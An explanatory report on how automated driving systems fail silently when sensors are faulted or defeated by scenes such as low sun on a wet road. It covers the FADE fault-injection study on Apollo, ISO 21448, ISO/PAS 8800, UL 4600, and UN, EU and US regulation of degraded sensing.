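The closest test of lasting sensor faults is FADE. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) used it in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* to inject 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults into Apollo, which combines data from both sensors.

The researchers ran each simulated scenario with and without the fault, and counted a violation only if the car had driven safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, running a red light, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination. For each scenario, a search program varied the details of the fault, such as the size and position of a crack, and kept the versions that brought the car closer to a collision or further from its normal path. The table gives the average number of violations per 100 scenarios.

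| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of position | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain on the sensor | 10.2 | 85.8 (rain and snow) |
| Snow on the sensor | 22.6 | 85.8 (rain and snow) |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Even the mildest lidar fault caused more violations (51.0) than the worst camera fault, a broken lens (34.2). Apollo takes the positions of obstacles mainly from the lidar, so a misaligned lidar misplaces the obstacles, while lidar data can compensate for a misaligned camera. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures*, which tested Autoware, also found lidar faults to be among the most serious. The ranking is weak evidence about cars without lidar, such as Tesla's.

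FADE searches for the most harmful version of each fault, so these numbers are not the probability that a fault causes a violation. When Tian and colleagues chose the versions at random instead, they found fewer violations. FADE is therefore good at revealing weaknesses but unsuitable for estimating risk.

A fault in the camera's colour balance caused 9.4 violations per 100 scenarios, all of them at traffic lights. When the image had a reddish tint, Apollo misclassified green lights as red and stopped. When it had a yellowish tint, Apollo misclassified yellow lights as green and drove on. The lidar cannot correct these errors because it does not measure colour.

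Lidar faults that imitate ageing, such as weak or missing beams, caused fewer violations than most other faults, probably because the remaining beams still covered most objects. Tian and colleagues suggest instead that the car can adapt as a lidar slowly gets worse, but the simulated drives were too short for slow adaptation.

Strong light that hit both sensors at once significantly increased the number of violations, because neither could fill in what the other had lost.

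Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes as other road users. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or turned the lidar, or shone a powerful torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of the violations from the covered lens recurred, along with about 80% of those from the moved or turned lidar and 92% of those from strong light. The simulator is therefore a reasonable guide to real failures of these kinds. But the tests included only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation, so they cannot measure how many dangerous faults the simulator misses.

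FADE measures how the car drives, not whether it raises an alarm, so a violation could follow a silent failure or one that Apollo detected but handled badly.

### Where the method stops

Engineers can calculate hardware metrics only if they can list a part's failure modes and estimate how often each occurs. A voltage regulator, for example, can fail high, fail low or fluctuate, and manufacturers have records of how often each happens. Engineers cannot list the ways a trained network might fail when given an altered image, or estimate their rates.

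Ceccarelli and Secci list raindrops on the lens as a single entry, but the average precision of one of their detectors, ResNet50, ranged from 21% to 87% depending on the pattern of drops. With scratches, another entry, it ranged from 60% to 87%, so no single severity rating fits either entry. They lacked the data to give credible risk ratings, a standard part of an FMEA, and concluded that how critical a failure is depends on the application.

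Engineers could split "rain" into hundreds of patterns and test each one. This would be better than a single entry, but the list would never be complete, and FADE's search suggests that a random selection can easily miss the worst cases. The results would also hold for only one version of the network, because retraining might change which patterns are harmful.

Treating the network's mistakes as systematic faults doesn't solve the problem either. In ordinary software, reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. But a network has millions of learned weights, and no particular group of them is responsible for detecting a pedestrian through a wet lens.

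The metrics can therefore look excellent even though they don't measure the main danger. If glare causes a network to miss a vehicle once every 1,000 hours of driving, that is a rate of a million FIT, compared with 15 FIT for undetected hardware failures in the example. The camera's single-point fault metric would still be 97%, because none of its parts has failed.

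## What do the rules require when a working sensor is defeated by the scene?

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, requires engineers to look for scenes in which a system behaves dangerously, reduce the danger, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Vehicle regulations are binding, but they differ in how firmly they require a car to detect that its sensing has degraded.

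### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups. The examples are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car in clear weather | Fog too thick for the camera, which engineers have tested |
| Unknown | An unusual lorry that the network happens to detect | A combination of light, road and object that nobody has tried |

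Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They change the design to address known hazards, then test the result. They look for unknown ones through long test drives, simulations with random variations, and crash reports. Each discovery moves a scenario from the unknown group to the known one. For example, few people outside the car industry knew that reflective strips could defeat automatic braking for pedestrians until IIHS tested them.

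A triggering condition is anything in the scene that turns a functional insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. It is hard to predict because it is often a combination of ordinary things.

The line between a fault and a trigger is not always clear. Possenti and colleagues note that combined faults often involve both. A windscreen pitted by years of grit scatters more sunlight than a new one, so sunlight that was harmless when the car was new may now hide a vehicle. An analysis of only the worn glass or only the sun could miss this.

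### Low sun on a wet road

Suppose a car is driving at 100 km/h towards the sun on a wet, level motorway, and another car has stopped in its lane. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the moving car needs 78 m to stop, so it has to detect the stopped car at least that far away.

The camera is 1.3 m above the road and the sun is 3° above the horizon. If the water on the road were perfectly smooth, the sun's reflection would appear 3° below the horizon, 25 m ahead. Rough asphalt stretches the reflection into a bright streak that reaches further up the road. At this shallow angle, water reflects about 70% of the sunlight. The rear of the stopped car lies between the horizon and 1° below it, so there is strong glare both above and below the car.

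The hazard is that the car does not brake for the stopped vehicle. Several insufficiencies could contribute:

- The lens scatters light across the image, and the sensor saturates.
- The network has had few training images of this kind.
- The engineers specified detection in low sun but assumed a dry road.

ISO 21448 classifies the first two as performance insufficiencies and the third as an insufficiency of specification. The third is easy to overlook because the system can pass every test derived from the specification.

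The triggering condition is the combination of the low sun, the wet road and the car's direction of travel, each of which might be harmless alone. A hood over the lens could block the direct sun but not its reflection from the road.

### Choosing a measure

Engineers can improve the system, restrict when it operates, or hand control to the driver.

| Measure | In this case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
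| Improve the system | Add a radar that can detect stopped vehicles | The radar may also brake for a steel plate in the road |
| Restrict its use | Slow down when the sun is low and ahead and the road is wet | The car has to recognise a wet road |
| Hand over control | Ask the driver to take over | The same sun is shining in the driver's eyes |

The third measure relies on a human driver as backup. This is useful when a camera image freezes, but less so in glare, which can defeat the camera and the driver at the same time (a common-cause failure).

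Restricting use has an advantage over detecting glare in the image, because the car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading even when glare has washed out the image. The restriction would also rule out little driving. At 48° north, roughly the latitude of Munich, the sun takes about an hour to climb to 10° at the equinox, and the rule would apply only on wet roads leading towards the sun.

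### Testing the measure

Suppose this scene occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the maker will accept one missed car per 100 million hours. The system may then miss at most 1 in 1,000 of these stopped cars. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3,000 runs without a miss. Meeting the scene that many times on ordinary roads would take about 300 million hours of driving.

Engineers therefore stage the scene with a dummy vehicle on a soaked test track. The sun climbs 1° in about six minutes at this latitude and season, so they may need powerful lamps to get enough runs at each height. They vary the height of the light, the amount of water and the colour of the dummy. In each run, they measure the distance at which the network first detects the dummy reliably, and check whether the car has already slowed enough to stop within that distance.

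Simulation can supply more runs, but engineers would have to repeat some of them on the track to check that the results match.

The requirement also depends on the estimate of how often the scene occurs. If it occurred once in 10,000 hours instead, the system could miss only 1 in 10,000 cars, and the same proof would take 30,000 runs. Testers therefore need to measure how often the scene occurs on real roads as well as stage it on a track.

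### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Under ISO 21448, the maker sets an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more harm than careful human drivers do, and derives test targets from it. The decision to release the vehicle is based on an argument that covers known and unknown scenarios.

Evidence about unknown scenarios is harder to get. To show that all of them together cause less than one dangerous miss per 100 million hours, a fleet would have to drive 300 million hours without one. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would drive that long in nine months. But most silent misses leave no trace, so a fleet with no recorded misses may still have had many.

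A fleet average can also mask a higher risk for some drivers. Someone who commutes east on winter mornings faces low sun far more often than the average driver, so a maker could meet a fleet-wide target while that driver's risk remained well above it.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained networks

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by a network's wrong outputs and by errors in the network's development and hardware. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

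It mainly adds requirements for data as part of the engineering process. Developers must specify what the training and test data should contain, check that the data meet that specification, and keep them up to date as the vehicle's use changes. In the low-sun case, they could require images that cover a range of sun heights, road surfaces and distances to stopped cars.

If glare hides the stopped car from the person labelling the image, they will mark the road as empty. Training on the image would then teach the network to treat this kind of glare as an empty road. If the same mistake is in the test data, the network's miss will count as a correct answer. Developers could avoid both problems by taking the label from lidar data or from a later frame in which the car is visible.

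ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an argument that the trained component is safe enough for its role. It does not set a minimum average precision or maximum calibration error that every detector must meet. A detector that is the car's only means of finding stopped vehicles needs stronger evidence than one backed up by a good radar.

### Safety cases

UL 4600, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, which the US standards body UL first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that the safety case must address, but it does not set road tests with pass marks.

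For the low-sun case, a maker could claim that the car always drives slowly enough to stop within its detection range. The evidence would include the track results, the exposure estimate and an analysis of what happens if the car mistakes a wet road for a dry one. An independent assessor would look for gaps in the argument.

UL 4600 also requires makers to use safety performance indicators to monitor whether their claims remain true after release. One indicator could be the share of stopped cars that the network first detects from less than 78 m away when the sun is low. If this share rose above a set limit, the claim would no longer hold and the maker would have to correct the system or the argument. Because a car can record late detections, the indicator could reveal a problem before a complete miss causes a crash.

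ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is a technical specification for designing and testing automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a driver must take over on request, while at Level 4 the vehicle can stop safely by itself. The specification connects functional safety, safety of the intended functionality and cybersecurity in one safety case for the whole vehicle. This matters when a measure in one part creates a hazard in another, such as when a more sensitive radar makes the car brake with no obstacle ahead.

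The weakness of any safety case is that its author wants the product approved. Independent assessment helps, but an assessor who sees only the maker's data may miss the same scenarios the maker did.

### The operational design domain as a legal limit

In much of the world, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. For automated vehicles, the approval applies to a stated operational design domain (ODD), which the maker chooses. The vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave the ODD.

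*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, requires the system to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity. The system must anticipate leaving its domain, and when it reaches the boundary it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

The vehicle's duty in low sun on a wet road therefore depends on whether the maker includes that condition in the domain. The vehicle has to drive safely in the condition if it is included, and has to recognise it and stop if it is excluded. The vehicle can meet neither duty if it does not notice the condition.

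Measuring light intensity alone would not be enough. A road can be brighter overall at noon than at sunset but have much less glare, because the sun is high above the camera's view. A boundary is useful only if it describes what limits the sensors in terms the car can measure.

### Regulation 157: range, speed and takeover

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, lets the driver stop watching the road but requires them to be available to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

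The United Nations text requires "strategies to detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce the detection range". Its examples are refusing to activate, returning control to the driver and slowing down. The detection range must account for sensor wear over the vehicle's lifetime.

In the 60 km/h version, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 m, and a testing body checks the declared value. With a half-second response and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 60 km/h needs 36 m to stop. The regulation also requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed it selects for the current conditions. If glare cut the range to 30 m, the system would have to drive at 54 km/h or less under the same assumptions.

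This link between range and speed is the regulation's strongest protection against the low-sun hazard, but it works only if the car has an accurate estimate of its current range. The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously, for example by confirming that it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since it was started. A car could pass that check on a dry road with the sun behind it, and the same detection would still satisfy the check after the car turned towards the sun on a wet road, where its range may be shorter.

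Once the system detects a failure or an unplanned event such as bad weather, it must prompt the driver to take over. It must make the warning stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must stop the car, but it normally may not start doing so until 10 seconds after the prompt. It may slow the car in the meantime, and should do so if its sensors are degraded.

One clause comes close to addressing silent failure: "A single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event." It applies when perception is wrong but nothing is broken. However, it uses "should" where most of the regulation uses "shall", and it covers only a single malfunction. It does not specify whether sunlight that defeats two cameras counts as one malfunction or two.

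The regulation also requires a data recorder, which stores events such as takeover requests, emergency braking, serious failures and detected collisions. The recorder does not have to store the object list, so after a crash caused by a silent miss, the record might show the collision and no earlier warning, but not whether the network had detected the other car.

### Regulation 171: a stricter duty for mud than for sun

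The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. An activated system must be able to detect and respond to failure conditions that affect safe operation, including sensor blockage and misalignment. It must then safely withdraw its assistance and notify the driver.

The duty is weaker when the system is outside its limits but has not failed. The system "shall aim to detect the applicable system boundaries", and the regulation's introduction explains that "shall aim to" marks requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. Manufacturers should consider fog and light conditions among these boundaries. Mud covering the camera therefore falls under the firm duty, while low sun probably falls under the weaker one, although either can hide the same car from the camera.

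If the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and go into stand-by. If it is only approaching one, it must do so "with appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not specify in seconds.

The maker may declare a boundary that the system cannot detect, but must then convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The obvious argument, that the driver is watching, is weaker in low sun, when the driver may not see the stopped car either. Regulation 171 warns that drivers trust a system more as it improves, and notes that driver monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering.

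The approval authority examines whether the maker has considered situations in which a fault-free system creates a risk through "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". This requirement puts the concern of ISO 21448 into regulation. To check the safety concept in practice, the authority simulates a failure in at least one unit, but not several failures at once. It also tests selected scenarios at the system's boundaries, which may include an object that is hard to detect. The car is tested in low sun on a wet road only if the authority selects that scenario.

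In the EU, makers do not have to fit the systems covered by Regulation 171, and its technical requirements are voluntary for those that do, according to a regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### Rules for driverless vehicles

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles addresses low sun most explicitly. The European Commission gives "low sunlight glaring cameras" as an example of a critical scenario and requires the system to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its domain. The regulation separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which covers missed and false detections and disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight.

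The EU regulation leaves the maker to choose the criteria for acceptable risk, using crash data and the performance of careful human drivers where available. It also requires the system to diagnose its own faults and to signal major failures as soon as it detects them. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the changes add provisions for automated valet parking and lift the limit on how many vehicles makers can have approved.

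A worldwide rule is close but not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described the rules as approved. But the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, only on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

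The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate agreement that includes the US and China. Countries apply the text by writing it into their own rules. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, quotes the requirement that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to its driving. Makers must describe their operational design domain, including weather and lighting.

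The UN rules depend more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They compare the system with a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. A careful driver dazzled by low sun slows down, so a system that keeps its speed falls short of this standard even if a human at that speed would also have missed the stopped car.

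The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology (*FIA's First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

### China and the United States

China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025, with physical tests and requirements for driver monitoring. For automated driving, China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation is based on the UN's global draft but has additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). More detail could make the duties easier to check, but the rules may still set no limits for glare or blocked sensors.

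In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without NHTSA approval. Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none requires a driver-assistance system to detect glare. NHTSA can still seek a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk.

A defect investigation can address a hazard that no rule covers. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's system has a defect if it fails to detect degraded cameras and warn the driver. A recall could also correct cars already on the road, while a new approval rule usually applies only to new vehicle types.

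NHTSA may act only after crashes, as it did in the Tesla case. It also has to show that a defect exists, whereas a maker applying for approval in Europe has to show that its system is safe. NHTSA began updating its guidance on automated driving in July 2026, with comments open for a year, but that guidance is voluntary, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Deadlines that start at detection

The table compares what the rules require when sensing degrades.

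| Rule | Duty to detect degraded sensing | Measurable limits | Left to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | Yes, including conditions that shorten the range | Range of at least 46 m (60 km/h version), stronger warning within 4 s | How much loss of range triggers a response |
| Regulation 171 | Firm for blocked or misaligned sensors, weaker for boundaries such as fog | Immediate notice after detection | Lead time, and which boundaries the system can detect |
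| EU 2022/1426 | Yes, for faults and for conditions such as fog and light | Immediate signal after detecting a major failure | Domain limits and acceptance criteria |
| UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart | General duty to detect and respond to relevant objects and events | Few strict pass marks | Domain, safety case and evidence |
| US federal rules | None in advance | None for degraded sensing | Nearly everything, subject to recall |

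The time limits in Regulations 157 and 171 and in the EU's performance requirements all start when the system detects the problem. A system that takes 30 seconds to detect glare and then warns immediately therefore meets the limit. In a silent failure, the system never detects the problem, so the time limit never starts. The general duty to drive safely still applies, but it doesn't include a numerical limit that an authority could test.

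A rule could close this gap by setting a time limit that starts when the sensing degrades. On a test track, the authority would know when it covered a lens or switched on a lamp, so it could measure the time until the car slowed or gave a warning. The limit would depend on speed. In the low-sun case, a car that can detect a stopped vehicle at 100 m but needs 78 m to stop has 22 m to spare, or 0.8 seconds.

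### Broad duties or fixed tests?

The best argument for broad, performance-based duties is that no list of tests can cover every trigger. IIHS's standard night-time test, for example, did not reveal the Honda CR-V's failure with reflective strips. Makers also design their systems to pass a fixed test. A duty to avoid foreseeable collisions covers reflective strips, wet roads and any triggers engineers discover later. It also lets makers adopt a better sensor or monitor without waiting for a new rule.

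Outsiders can repeat fixed tests and use them to compare cars. These tests also depend less than a safety case does on the maker's honesty and on an authority's ability to find a flaw in a long argument. A small authority can measure whether a car stops, even if it has few people who can judge a neural network's safety case.

A pass can still be weak evidence of a capability. Under Regulation 171, a maker can declare a capability if the system shows the required behaviour in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. If the authority runs ten tests, a system with a true success rate of 80% has a 38% chance of succeeding in at least nine and so passing.

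The two approaches work better together. A regulation can require a measurable result, such as slowing down before the detection range falls below the stopping distance, and leave the choice of sensors and software to the manufacturer. The authority can choose the sun height, road surface and obstacle for each test without announcing them in advance. This makes it harder to design a car just to pass the test, but the authority can only choose from triggers that someone has thought of.
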